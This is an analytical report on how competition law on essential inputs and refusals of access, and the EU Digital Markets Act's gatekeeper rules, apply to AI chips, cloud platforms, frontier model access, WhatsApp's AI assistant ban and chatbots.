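A developer that can find no spare accelerators depends on whichever company still has some, even if that company has a small market share. Competition law addresses this kind of dependence through cases on essential inputs, which rivals or customers need and cannot obtain or reproduce elsewhere on workable terms. In these cases, courts decide when the owner of such an input must share it with competitors. The owner must have market power over the input, but it can be small in the market where competitors want to use it. A company with few chatbot users could therefore break the law by denying rival chatbot developers an essential input that only it controls.

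Courts are reluctant to order a company to share an essential input with its competitors. A company that expects to share a bridge or a network has less reason to build one, and competitors who can use it have less reason to build their own. A court that orders access also has to set a fair price and keep checking that the owner provides the service properly.

### The American cases

In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), a group of railway companies had bought the bridges, ferry and terminals that trains used to cross the Mississippi at St. Louis. No other railway could enter or pass through the city without using these facilities. The Supreme Court ordered the group to admit other railways as joint owners or let them use the facilities on equal terms.

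*MCI v. AT&T* (1983) turned this idea into a test. MCI sold long-distance calls and needed to connect its lines to the local telephone networks that AT&T owned. A federal appeals court upheld the jury's finding that AT&T had unlawfully refused some of the connections. It said that a claimant in such a case must prove four things:

- A monopolist controls the essential facility.
- A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
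- The monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it.
- The monopolist could feasibly have provided it.

A claimant can also rely on *Aspen Skiing* (1985), which does not require an essential facility. The owner of three of the four ski mountains in Aspen stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, and refused to sell lift tickets to its rival even at the full retail price. The rival's share of skiers fell from about 20 per cent to 11 per cent over the next four seasons. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the larger company, which had given up immediate sales and customers' goodwill to weaken a competitor.

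*Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) narrowed both routes. A customer of one of Verizon's rivals complained that Verizon filled the rivals' orders for network connections late and badly. The Supreme Court rejected the claim. Verizon dealt with these rivals only because a 1996 statute forced it to, so it had not ended a voluntary arrangement, as the defendant in *Aspen Skiing* had. The court added that it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine, and that the doctrine serves no purpose where a regulator can already order access.

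According to Shishene Jing, who worked on the US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI partnerships, a claimant since *Trinko* has had to show that the monopolist gave up profitable business and that only a wish to harm competitors explains why. That is hard to prove. The complaint in *Trinko* was about poor service, which also matters for AI because a cloud provider or developer would be more likely to serve a competitor badly than to refuse it outright.

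### The European cases

The leading European case is *Bronner* (1998). Oscar Bronner published an Austrian newspaper with less than 4 per cent of national circulation, and wanted a much larger publisher, Mediaprint, to deliver it through the country's only nationwide newspaper home-delivery service. *Platforms of dominant companies and mandatory interoperability*, a note by the law firm Dirkzwager, lists the three conditions the EU's Court of Justice set for a refusal of access to be abusive. The refusal must be likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking for access, it must lack an objective justification, and access must be indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute.

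Bronner could sell through the post, shops and kiosks, and the court counted these as substitutes even if they were less convenient. It also wasn't enough that a small newspaper couldn't afford its own delivery service. Bronner would have had to show that a second delivery service was uneconomic even for newspapers with a circulation as large as Mediaprint's.

IMS Health sold data on medicine sales in Germany. It had divided the country into 1,860 areas and held copyright in that division. Drug companies had organised their work around these areas, so a rival that divided the country differently had trouble selling to them. In *IMS Health* (2004) the Court of Justice held that refusing to license such a right can be abusive if the refusal blocks a new product that customers want, has no justification and excludes all competition in the market the rival wants to enter. The case suggests that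 an input can become essential because customers have built their own systems around it.

In *Microsoft* (2007), rival makers of server software needed technical information to make their products work smoothly with Windows computers. Microsoft withheld it, and the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's decision against the company. Rivals were still in business, but the court found it enough that the refusal risked eliminating effective competition.

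The test changed most in 2025, in a case about Google's refusal to make JuicePass work with Android Auto, its system for showing phone apps on a car's screen. JuicePass, an app from the Italian energy company Enel, helped drivers find and book charging points. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million for the refusal. According to Van Bael & Bellis (2025), Google mainly argued that access could not be indispensable because drivers were increasingly using JuicePass without Android Auto.

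A dominant company's refusal to give access to its platform can be abusive even if access isn't indispensable to the company asking for it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), a press release, this applies if the dominant company developed the platform with a view to letting others use it, and access would make the other company's app more attractive to consumers. The indispensability test from *Bronner* still applies to infrastructure that a company built solely for its own business. In this case, Google had refused to make the JuicePass app work with Android Auto. JuicePass's growth did not clear Google, because the app might have grown faster with access.

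A dominant company can still refuse access that would compromise the platform's security or is technically impossible. If access only requires new software, the company must write it within a reasonable time, and it may charge an appropriate price.

Castillo de la Torre (2025), a director in the Commission's Legal Service, argues in *Android Auto (C-233/23)*, slides giving his personal views, that *Bronner* was always the exception and that predictions of dramatic consequences are overblown. He also points to a part of the judgment that could help in AI cases. When the rival's market is still developing, an authority need not define it precisely, but must identify it, even if only as a potential market, and show that the refusal could harm competition there. The authority must still prove dominance over the platform.

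### A cluster of advanced chips

A new developer seeking time on a rival's data centre as large as SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 would struggle to show that nobody could duplicate the cluster. *MCI*'s wording concerns what a competitor could practically build, which might help a start-up without the money. The *Bronner* test is harder to meet because it concerns what a company as large as the owner could build, and several companies of that size have built comparable clusters.

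Whether the owner has refused access, and which rule a court would apply to the refusal, depends on why it built the cluster. Meta kept its computing power for itself, so in the EU *Bronner* would apply. SpaceXAI mostly used its own data centres before it rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Castillo de la Torre focuses on the company's purpose when it decided to develop the infrastructure, so the later rental might not bring Colossus under the *Android Auto* rule, which is easier for a company seeking access to satisfy. Cutting off an existing customer would still look suspicious, as he notes it has in the past.

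The owner of a compute cluster can refuse a newcomer on the ground that the cluster is full. This defence fits *MCI*'s fourth condition, because the owner could serve the newcomer only by evicting someone else. The Court of Justice considered a shortage in *BP v Commission* (1978). During the 1973 oil crisis, BP cut petrol deliveries to an occasional Dutch customer much more sharply than deliveries to its regular ones. The Commission found this abusive, but the court annulled the decision and accepted that BP could put regular customers first. A developer that starts in 2027 would probably be in the occasional customer's position, behind OpenAI and Anthropic, which have long contracts. An authority would have a better case over capacity that is still under construction and not yet promised to anyone.

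Chips are a stronger candidate for an essential input than any one cluster, since Nvidia sells most of the world's accelerators. Jing argues that Nvidia could break American law if it favoured the AI companies it has invested in, such as OpenAI and xAI, over their competitors when it allocates scarce chips. She reports no public evidence that it has done so. She also thinks Nvidia's duty to its shareholders would require such favouritism. That seems too strong, because undersupplying other customers would give them a reason to buy from AMD or design their own chips.

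The shortage makes the accusation serious but also hard to prove. If Nvidia can sell every chip at the same price, it loses nothing now by selling to OpenAI instead of a smaller developer, so the claimant can't point to a sacrifice of profit. Evidence that Nvidia had turned down a higher offer from the smaller developer would change that. EU law doesn't require a sacrifice of profit. It also forbids a dominant company to apply different conditions to equivalent transactions if that puts some customers at a competitive disadvantage, so the Commission might not need to prove that the input is essential.

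### A cloud platform

Amazon, Microsoft and Google built their clouds for outside customers, so an AI company that one of them turned away would not have to prove under *Android Auto* that the cloud was indispensable. It would still have to prove dominance, and the market shares that the CMA found for Microsoft and Amazon might well be too low. The claim would fail more readily under American law, because no cloud company is a monopolist and a customer can rent from another.

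Outright refusals also seem unlikely, because these companies earn money from every customer they accept. A developer would be more likely to complain that its supplier delivered new accelerators late or gave its own models the best machines. Jing adds that there is a risk even when the service is perfect, because a company that rents out computing power can see how heavily a customer uses it and when the customer trains new models. That information is useful to a supplier that trains competing models, as SpaceXAI does. There is rarely doubt that a supplier could feasibly provide ordinary processors and storage, but it can plausibly blame the accelerator shortage for almost any delay in supplying accelerators.

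Microsoft's server software fits the cases better than its cloud. A business whose programs run only on Windows Server can't replace it with a competitor's product. Microsoft licenses it to Amazon and Google, so the dispute is about the higher prices that the CMA found they sometimes paid. In EU law, a margin squeeze occurs when a dominant supplier charges its rivals so much for an input that they can't profitably match its own prices. EU courts don't require the input to be indispensable in such cases, so the main hurdle would be showing that Microsoft is dominant in the software.

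### Access to a frontier model

A company that builds a coding assistant on Claude could turn to OpenAI, Google or an open-weight model if Anthropic cut it off. These are substitutes under *Bronner* even if they are somewhat worse. The company's best reply would be to cite *IMS Health* and argue that its customers had built so much around Claude that they would not accept another model. That might be true of a few products, but many businesses already pay two developers, so it can't be true of most.

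Developers mostly sell access to anyone who pays. An important exception came in April 2026, when Anthropic released a general model, Claude Opus 4.7, to all its customers but limited a more capable one, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 12 partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) estimates that this shut out about 95 per cent of paying customers. Mythos Preview was far ahead of Opus 4.7 in cybersecurity, so an excluded security company might have had no real substitute for it. But the partners included Google and Microsoft, so the restricted release is weak evidence of a plan to exclude rivals.

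Lack of capacity is a weaker defence for refusing to supply a model than for refusing access to a cluster. Once a developer has trained a model, it can serve another small customer with very few extra chips, though a customer the size of Microsoft would need a great many. Safety is a stronger defence, since the Court of Justice accepted in *Android Auto* that threats to a platform's security can justify a refusal. A model that is good at breaking into computers mainly endangers people other than its developer, so a court would have to extend that reasoning, but it's hard to imagine one ordering Anthropic to sell such a model to everybody.

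### When worse service pays

A developer that competes with its own customers can harm them without refusing to supply anyone. Besanson's paper, published in April 2026, models this formally for inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests.

A developer profits from slowing down a rival that runs on its model only if enough of the rival's users switch to the developer's own product. Suppose a developer earns $20 a month from each user of its own coding assistant, and $5 a month from each user of a rival assistant that runs on its model. It slows down the rival's requests, and 100 of the rival's users leave. The developer loses $500 a month in API income. If 40 of the 100 move to its own assistant, it gains $800, for a net profit of $300. If only 20 do, it gains $400, for a net loss of $100. The break-even point is 25 of every 100 users who leave, or 5 divided by 20.

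In Besanson's model, a single provider sells inference to several identical rivals and also runs an app of its own. It first sets the API price and the quality of service that each app receives, which covers matters such as speed and reliability. The rivals then decide whether to enter. Those that do choose how much effort to put into their apps, and consumers pick an app on quality and price. The provider gives its own app better service than the rivals' apps when

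α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] > p × ρ × η / q

The left side is what the provider gains in its own app business, where α is the fraction of an app's quality that depends on inference, m is the provider's margin on its app, S is that app's market share and s is each rival's share. The right side is the API income the provider gives up, where p is the API price, ρ is the probability that a rival enters, η is how strongly that probability responds to the quality of service, and q is the quality that rivals receive.

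So the gap in service widens when apps depend more on inference or the provider's own app earns more, and narrows when API prices are high or rivals leave readily. In the bracket, 1 − S is the gain from improving service for the provider's own app, and s is the gain from worsening service for a rival. If the provider's app has 40 per cent of the market and each rival has 5 per cent, the bracket is 0.60 + 0.05, so over nine-tenths of the gain comes from improving the provider's own app. A provider would thus mostly reserve its best service for its own app, which courts find harder to condemn than sabotage.

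Besanson extends the model to providers that treat rivals well until they are locked in and then let service decline, to assistants that steer users towards the provider's own tools, and to models held back for chosen partners. The six predictions are that

- service gaps grow with the number and reach of the provider's own products;
- steering grows with the difficulty of observing it;
- service gaps widen after rivals are locked in;
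- the harm is greatest in uses that depend heavily on inference;
- restricted releases divide customers into two groups with clearly different capabilities;
- gaps from restricted releases last longer than gaps in service.

None of these has been properly tested. Before Opus 4.7 came out, developers complained that its predecessor had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to Mythos. Anthropic denied this. Besanson treats the episode as a hypothesis, because a chip shortage or a change in customers' requests would look much the same from outside.

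Besanson also applies the model to particular companies, but this part is much less convincing. On a scale from 0 to 1, Google has a service gap of 0.27, the highest of the group, and OpenAI has 0.20. Anthropic's consumer business has about 0.02, because most of the company's revenue comes from selling access to other companies. The paper describes these figures as illustrations based largely on judgement, but they don't follow even from its own inputs. For Google it assumes α = 0.80, a margin of 0.40, 20 rivals and a cost parameter of 1, which give a gap of at most 0.084 before subtracting any lost API income. The paper also describes the number of businesses a provider owns as a main driver of the ranking, but its measure of this does not appear in the formula.

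The largest limitation of Besanson's model, which Besanson acknowledges, is that it assumes a single provider. In the coding example, the rival assistant might respond to slow service by moving all its users to another developer's model. If it had 1,000 users, the original developer would lose $5,000 a month to gain at most a few hundred dollars. Competition among three frontier developers makes that threat credible for many apps, and software that routes requests between models makes it more so. Besanson's model fits best where an app depends on one developer's special features. Besanson singles out coding agents, where Claude Code competes with tools that run on Anthropic's API. In April 2026 there was no public evidence that Anthropic favoured Claude Code, but the company's growth since then makes the question more pressing.

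### Auditing the service

The essay *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) proposes measuring such favouritism with an audit that compares how a provider treats its own apps and outside customers. The auditor would hold the region, load and service tier constant, then measure the slowest response times, the error rates and how often the provider rejected requests because a customer had reached its quota.

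The auditor would investigate any difference above a threshold, for example 15 per cent, that lasted seven days and that the provider could not explain by documented, objective criteria. If 95 per cent of requests from the provider's own assistant finished within 4 seconds, and the same share from a rival's took up to 4.8 seconds, the gap would be 20 per cent and the auditor would ask why. The auditor would also check whether AI agents that choose tools or services for the user picked the provider's own more often than quality and relevance could justify.

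Besanson and Celani look for customers who could switch only with real difficulty and a provider that competes with those customers and has the technical means to treat them worse. They do not require the model to be indispensable. Their approach borrows from the economics of raising rivals' costs, in which a company can profit by making its competitors a little slower or more expensive without driving them out. An audit along these lines would probably have detected the kind of poor service alleged in *Trinko*, but it would not have made that service unlawful.

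The audit would be hard to run. A developer's own app may be faster because its software sits in the same data centre as the model, or because it stores answers to common requests. Besanson suggests sending identical requests through the app and the API at the same time of day, over several months, with the same hidden instructions and search tools on both. Someone would have to decide which differences the test should remove, and a provider would argue that all of them are part of its product.

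The case for such a duty predates Besanson's model. In a 2023 working paper for the Brookings Institution, the economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek urged competition authorities to stop a monopoly over the most capable AI models from spreading to the products that use them. A developer that treats every app equally has to win app customers with a better app. The argument is strongest if the developer has a monopoly, and it weakens with each comparable AI model on the market. Integration also has benefits, since a team that builds the AI model and the app together may make both better. Even Besanson concludes that perfect equality would discourage investment, and would allow a gap of about 0.10 to 0.15 on the scale in Besanson's model, a range chosen by judgement.

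Besanson would impose these duties on a provider if customers depended on it, it competed with them, switching was costly and it had been shown to discriminate. Besanson argues that Google and OpenAI meet all four conditions. But nobody had systematically measured the service they gave outsiders, and the paper relies on the gaps in service that its model implies. A regulator would need to audit a provider's service before designating it.

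### Meta and the assistants on WhatsApp

The European Commission has already applied the law on refusing access in a case involving AI assistants, where the input is Meta's messaging service WhatsApp.

Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp for Business API. Several AI companies, including OpenAI with ChatGPT and smaller companies such as Luzia, used it to offer their assistants inside the app. On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to exclude general-purpose assistants. According to Verdict's *EC signals interim measures over Meta’s WhatsApp AI restrictions*, the ban covered new providers at once and existing ones from 15 January 2026. Businesses could still use AI for support, such as answering customers' questions, but Meta's own assistant was the only general-purpose one left on WhatsApp.

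Competition authorities in Italy and Brazil were the first to act against Meta's ban on rival AI assistants on WhatsApp, and they obtained exemptions for their countries, according to Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a stress test for interim measures*. The European Commission opened its investigation in December 2025 and sent Meta formal objections in February. Meta let the assistants back in on 4 March, for a fee. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, according to its *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026).

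This was an interim order, which the Commission can make before proving its case if it shows an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. On that lower standard, the Commission found that Meta had been dominant in consumer communication apps in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023. This finding did not depend on Meta's share of the market for AI assistants. The Commission also found that the ban was a refusal of access to infrastructure that Meta had previously opened to others, and that the fee was in practice the same as a ban.

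Feasibility was easier to show here than it would be for a chip cluster. Meta had served the assistants for free until January, so the order only required it to resume doing so, as the Commission's competition chief pointed out in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026). The Commission rejected Meta's argument that the assistants put technical strain on its systems, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, which covers the full text published in October 2026.

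The real dispute is whether WhatsApp is indispensable to rival AI assistants. Meta says that people can find these assistants in app stores, on websites and on their devices, and that the Commission wrongly treats WhatsApp as a key channel, as AFP's *EU warns Meta it must open up WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots* reported in February. This would be a very good defence under *Bronner*, because ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of people mostly without WhatsApp.

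Lawyers disagree about whether *Bronner* applies. The law firm Steptoe notes in *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* that an abuse is easier to find when a company withdraws access than when it refuses access from the start. Steptoe still expects the final decision to depend on whether WhatsApp is "genuinely indispensable" to the assistants. The competition blogger escadas, in *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, thinks *Android Auto* settles the question because Meta clearly built the interface for other companies to use.

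The blogger has the stronger argument. Google had opened Android Auto only to media and messaging apps, and that did not protect it. This weakens any reply from Meta that it built the interface for shops and airlines to talk to their customers and never meant it for rival assistants.

The requirement that access be free is more open to challenge. In *Android Auto*, the Court of Justice allowed the platform's owner to ask for a fair and proportionate payment. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports Meta's complaint that the order lets OpenAI use for free a product that European companies pay for. The Commission answers that the order preserves the terms that existed before the ban, and that Meta's fee was too high for any competitor to sustain. A final decision might well allow a lower fee.

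Meta appealed the interim order to the General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. At the start of December, the appeal and the main investigation were both still pending. The order lasts until the Commission reaches a final decision or until June 2029, whichever comes first. The court can suspend an interim order quickly. It suspended the Commission's 2001 order against IMS Health within months because it seriously doubted the legal assessment.

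The order came nearly five months after the ban took full effect, which is fast for an Article 102 case but slow for a start-up that relied on WhatsApp for its customers. Meta was already a gatekeeper under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which sets duties in advance, but Steptoe explains that none of those duties applied. The Act requires Meta to open WhatsApp to competing messaging services, but not to AI assistants that want to use the business interface.

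## How does the EU's Digital Markets Act pick out gatekeepers in cloud and AI?

The European Commission can designate a company as a gatekeeper under the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) without defining a relevant market, finding dominance or showing an abuse. The company must offer a type of service that the Act lists and meet three conditions. By April 2026 the Commission had designated seven companies for a total of 23 services. The companies were Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance (which owns TikTok), Meta and Microsoft. None of the 23 services was a cloud service or a chatbot.

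### The test and its thresholds

The Act lists ten types of service, which it calls core platform services: online intermediation (such as app stores and marketplaces), search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging services, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising. The list does not include AI models or chips, so the Commission could not, for example, designate Nvidia as a gatekeeper for its accelerators, however many it sold.

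The three conditions are broad, so the Act attaches numbers to each. A company that reaches all the numbers is presumptively a gatekeeper.

| Condition | The presumption applies if the company |
|---|---|
| It has a significant impact on the EU's internal market | had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and offers the same service in at least three member states |
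| Its service is an important gateway for business users to reach end users | had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users of the service in the EU in the last financial year |
| Its position is entrenched and durable, or foreseeably will be in the near future | passed both user thresholds in each of the last three financial years |

Business users are those who use the service to supply their own customers, and everyone else is an end user. On a marketplace, the shops are business users and the shoppers are end users. The Act therefore covers companies that stand between businesses and their customers, which is a narrower group than companies with market power. A company whose customers cannot do without it is still not a gateway if no other business reaches customers through it.

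A company that passes every threshold must notify the Commission within two months, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it. With its notification, the company can argue that it does not meet the conditions for designation despite passing the thresholds. If its arguments do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions, the Commission may reject them without further inquiry. If they do, the Commission can open an investigation, which it tries to finish within five months.

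The Commission had received 15 of these rebuttals by April 2026, according to its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026). It accepted seven outright, rejected three and investigated the other five. So in nearly half the cases, it agreed without investigating that the thresholds had picked out the wrong service. Gmail and Outlook.com both passed the thresholds, but the Commission decided they were not important gateways, partly because email runs on open standards, which let a business write to a Gmail user from any email service.

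The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) records two more refusals to designate, for Apple Ads and Apple Maps, in February 2026. Rivals can challenge such decisions. The browser company Opera has gone to court because the Commission did not designate Microsoft for its Edge browser. ByteDance contested its own designation, arguing among other things that TikTok was a challenger to the established platforms. The EU's General Court rejected the case in July 2024 and approved the way the Commission handles rebuttals. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in spring 2026. OpenAI would probably argue similarly that ChatGPT is a challenger to Google.

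The Commission can also withdraw a designation. Meta restricted Facebook Marketplace to sales between consumers. In April 2025 the Commission found that Marketplace had had fewer than 10,000 business users in the previous year and withdrew its designation, the first time it had done so. The Act forbids a company to split up a service to get under the thresholds, but Meta had changed who could use Marketplace. A chatbot developer could likewise avoid the Act's duties by closing its product to outside businesses, which would then have less access than before.

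### Designation without the numbers

The Commission can designate a company that misses the thresholds if it shows that the company meets the three conditions anyway. It may consider the company's size, user numbers, network effects, data advantages, economies of scale and scope, lock-in, ownership of several connected businesses, and any other structural feature of the company or service. Lock-in includes switching costs and the habits that keep people from trying to switch. The Commission must also take account of foreseeable developments, such as a planned merger, and it aims to finish its assessment within 12 months. It used this route in April 2024 to designate Apple for iPadOS, its tablet operating system.

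Much of this evidence would also appear in a dominance case, where an authority applying Article 102 can start from market share benchmarks of 50 and 40 per cent. The Act has no such benchmark for this evidence, and it does not specify how much lock-in, or how many connected businesses, would make a company a gatekeeper. This gives the Commission a good deal of freedom and makes the result harder for companies to predict.

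The third condition also covers a company whose position isn't entrenched yet but foreseeably will be. If the Commission designates a company on this ground, it may choose from nine of the Act's duties, imposing only those needed to stop the company from becoming entrenched by unfair means. The nine include letting business users offer different prices elsewhere, letting users take their data with them and not making it hard to leave. They do not include the ban on ranking the gatekeeper's own products above its rivals', which is probably the duty that would matter most to a shop selling through a chatbot. As of April 2026 the Commission had never used this lighter regime.

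### Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds

The Act has covered cloud computing from the start, but no provider notified the Commission about its cloud in 2023, when the Commission made its first designations. The big providers said they did not meet the thresholds, which is plausible given how the Act counts users. A cloud's end users are those who use its services in return for some kind of payment, and its business users are those who provide their own cloud services from its data centres.

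If a hotel chain runs its booking site on AWS, the chain counts as an end user because it pays Amazon. A guest who books a room also uses Amazon's computers but apparently doesn't count, because the guest is the hotel's customer. A cloud provider could therefore host the websites of half of Europe's businesses and still fall far short of 45 million end users. Several organisations that answered the Commission's consultation blamed these definitions for keeping cloud providers below the threshold, and urged the Commission to designate gatekeepers by the route that doesn't use numerical thresholds.

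On 18 November 2025 the Commission opened three market investigations into cloud computing (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). One concerned AWS and another Microsoft Azure. The third, which targets no company, is examining whether the Act's duties suit cloud services. It covers obstacles to using several clouds together, limits on businesses' access to their data, the bundling of services and one-sided contracts.

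On 25 June 2026 the Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that, in its preliminary view, both qualify as gatekeepers for their cloud services. The European Commission's press release, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), gives reasons that vary in strength and no figures for any of them.

The easiest condition to meet is a significant impact on the internal market, because it applies to the whole company. Amazon and Microsoft are already gatekeepers for other services, such as Amazon's marketplace and Microsoft's Windows, so both have already met it.

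The gateway condition is harder. The Commission points out that AWS and Azure are the largest and second largest clouds in the EU and says that businesses reach their customers through them. But unlike Amazon's marketplace, AWS doesn't help customers find businesses. A bank finds its own customers, and AWS runs the machines that serve them. A cloud is a gateway only in the sense that a business cut off from it would lose contact with its customers until it moved elsewhere. The legislature must have thought this could be enough, because it put cloud computing on the list. Even so, Amazon and Microsoft have an obvious argument to make in court.

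Lock-in is the best supported of the Commission's grounds. The Commission found that both clouds have very large, settled user bases, high switching costs and many connected products. The CMA's finding that customers rarely switch cloud providers also supports this ground.

The Commission also thinks that the two companies' capacity and investment have significantly outpaced their competitors'. This alone is ambiguous evidence of market power. A newcomer will struggle to match spending on that scale, but companies also spend heavily when competing hard for new customers.

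According to the Commission, Amazon's and Microsoft's AI tools and partnerships have become a decisive factor when businesses buy cloud services, and AWS and Azure seem to keep much of the extra demand that AI creates. It is plausible that a model draws customers to a cloud if no other cloud sells it, but less plausible for Claude, which customers can get through Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

Finally, the Commission relies on the companies' lead over many years as evidence of an entrenched and durable position. TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* reports that AWS has about 30 per cent of the European market and Azure 25 per cent. If the Commission confirms its view, the Act will cover two companies whose market shares would probably be too small for a case under Article 102.

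### What the companies reply

Amazon says that competition in Europe is healthy, and The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* reports its argument that European customers have more choice of cloud than ever. That choice matters much less to a business that has already built its systems on AWS than to one that hasn't picked a cloud yet, and the Commission's case is mainly about businesses already on AWS.

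Amazon also complains of overlapping rules, since the EU's Data Act already requires cloud providers to make their services work with others. This may be a good reason to drop or adapt some of the gatekeeper duties, but it does not affect whether AWS meets the three conditions.

Microsoft objects that the Commission is ignoring the growing power of Google Cloud. Google's position is not a defence for Microsoft under the Act, because the Commission judges each service separately. But the objection has some value as evidence. Google, the third-largest provider, has been gaining share while Amazon and Microsoft lose it, which makes the market look less entrenched.

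A falling market share doesn't mean that a provider's existing customers are leaving. Amazon's share fell from 29 to 26 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 because it was winning a smaller part of the new business, but its cloud revenue still rose by about 39 per cent, as the whole market grew by about 55 per cent.

Microsoft could also say that the Commission's reasoning about AI fits Google at least as well, since Google is active in every layer of the AI supply chain. If AI tools and partnerships help to make a cloud a gatekeeper, it is hard to see why Google Cloud should avoid designation for long. Google is already a gatekeeper for other services, and the Commission must look for new candidates at least once a year, so it could investigate Google Cloud without a change in the law. In the meantime, the two leaders would have duties that their fastest-growing large rival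 did not.

The Commission's 12-month target passed on 18 November 2026 without a decision, although Bloomberg's sources had expected one that month. On 30 November, a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*, cited two people with direct knowledge who said the Commission would designate both clouds, probably within weeks. The Commission had still not decided in early December. Once designated, each company would have six months to comply.

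The two people also said that AWS and Azure would face new conditions on top of the existing duties, but gave no details. The third investigation is meant to settle whether cloud services need different duties, and its report isn't due until May 2027.

### Is a chatbot a virtual assistant?

AI developers have the opposite problem from AWS, which provides a type of service the Act lists but misses the numerical thresholds. OpenAI meets some of the thresholds, but its products may not fall into any listed category. The Act has no category for AI models, so the Commission would have to fit a developer's product into one of the ten that exist.

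The category in the Act most likely to cover AI chatbots is the virtual assistant, which the legislature wrote when the best-known examples were Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri. The Act defines a virtual assistant as software that processes demands, tasks or questions and, on that basis, "provides access to other services or controls connected physical devices". Any chatbot processes questions, but one that only writes answers falls outside the definition because it neither gives access to other services nor controls devices.

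*The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, points to the apps that OpenAI has built into ChatGPT. These let people browse and buy other companies' products without leaving the conversation. A chatbot that does this provides access to other services on any ordinary reading. The same reasoning covers Claude when a user connects it to an outside service, such as an email account, and has it act there.

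The reasoning doesn't extend to how Anthropic earns most of its money. When a software company builds a coding tool on Claude through the API, Anthropic supplies the model, but the software company provides the tool and deals with its users. The evidence of market power was strongest in business access to the best models for coding, which the virtual assistant category would largely leave out.

The Commission could try to classify API access as a cloud computing service, as Synergy does when it includes Anthropic in its cloud rankings. But it would then face the same counting problem as with AWS, and Anthropic has about 2 per cent of the market.

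### OpenAI and Anthropic against the thresholds

The financial threshold is no obstacle for OpenAI or Anthropic, because a company can meet it with a market value of €75 billion instead of €7.5 billion of EU turnover in each of the last three years. Neither could plausibly show that turnover, since OpenAI expected little more than $13 billion worldwide in 2025. But investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion late in 2025, and Anthropic was worth $2 trillion when it listed in November 2026, more than twenty times the requirement, although the Commission would use the average market value over a full financial year.

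ChatGPT also has enough end users. For a virtual assistant, the Act counts anyone who uses it at least once in a month, for example by asking a question. ChatGPT's search function alone had about 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. That figure is three and a half times the threshold and leaves out people who use ChatGPT without searching the web.

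The business-user threshold is the obstacle to presuming that OpenAI is a gatekeeper. A virtual assistant's business users are the developers who offer an app for it or make an existing app work through it, and OpenAI would need 10,000 of them in the EU in each of three consecutive financial years. If it first passed that number in 2026, the presumption could not apply until early 2029.

The search engine category would be quicker. There, a business user is any business whose website is in the search engine's index, so ChatGPT must have far more than 10,000 of them. The Commission already treats ChatGPT as a search engine under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, and *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that OpenAI has reported it as one under that law since 2024. If 2025 was the first year in which ChatGPT's search function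 had 45 million monthly users in the EU, the three-year presumption would apply from early 2028. But the Act counts services separately when people use them for different purposes, even within one product. A search engine designation would cover searching the web, and might well not cover shopping through apps in ChatGPT.

Claude would probably have too few users to qualify under either heading, because Anthropic mainly supplies other businesses and has a much smaller consumer product than OpenAI. Anthropic is therefore less likely than OpenAI to become a gatekeeper, even though it takes a larger share of businesses' spending on model access. The Act measures how many people a company reaches directly, so it can miss a developer that is powerful but has few direct users.

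The Commission could designate OpenAI now, without relying on the numerical thresholds, if it showed that ChatGPT is an important gateway and will foreseeably be entrenched. It could then apply the lighter rules. But a very large number of users may not be enough, since the Commission decided that Gmail was not a gateway despite having them. Most people who ask ChatGPT to explain a contract or fix a spreadsheet are not looking for a business to buy from. The Commission would need evidence that shops, airlines or software companies depend on ChatGPT for a substantial part of their customers. Such evidence may emerge, but ChatGPT's apps are recent, and many businesses can still reach the same people through Google, app stores and their own websites.

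### The April 2026 review

The Commission must review the Act every three years. The first review, the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), found that the Act was fit for purpose and needed no amendment. On AI, the Commission promised to assess whether to designate some services as virtual assistants, and to consider whether the Act's duties need updating. No company had notified it of a virtual assistant that passed the thresholds.

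The Act's duties apply without any new designation to AI built into a service already on the gatekeepers' list, such as the AI summaries in Google Search. The Commission is monitoring whether those summaries comply. AI developers can also benefit from the Act before it binds them. Under a July 2026 decision on Google's search data, chatbots with a search function can qualify for access to that data.

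Many respondents to the consultation wanted the Commission to enforce the existing rules firmly and designate the major cloud services. Many others wanted to change the Act, some by adding a category for generative AI that would cover both models and chatbots. A smaller group, including gatekeepers and their allies, urged caution, arguing that competition in AI was strong and the services were new.

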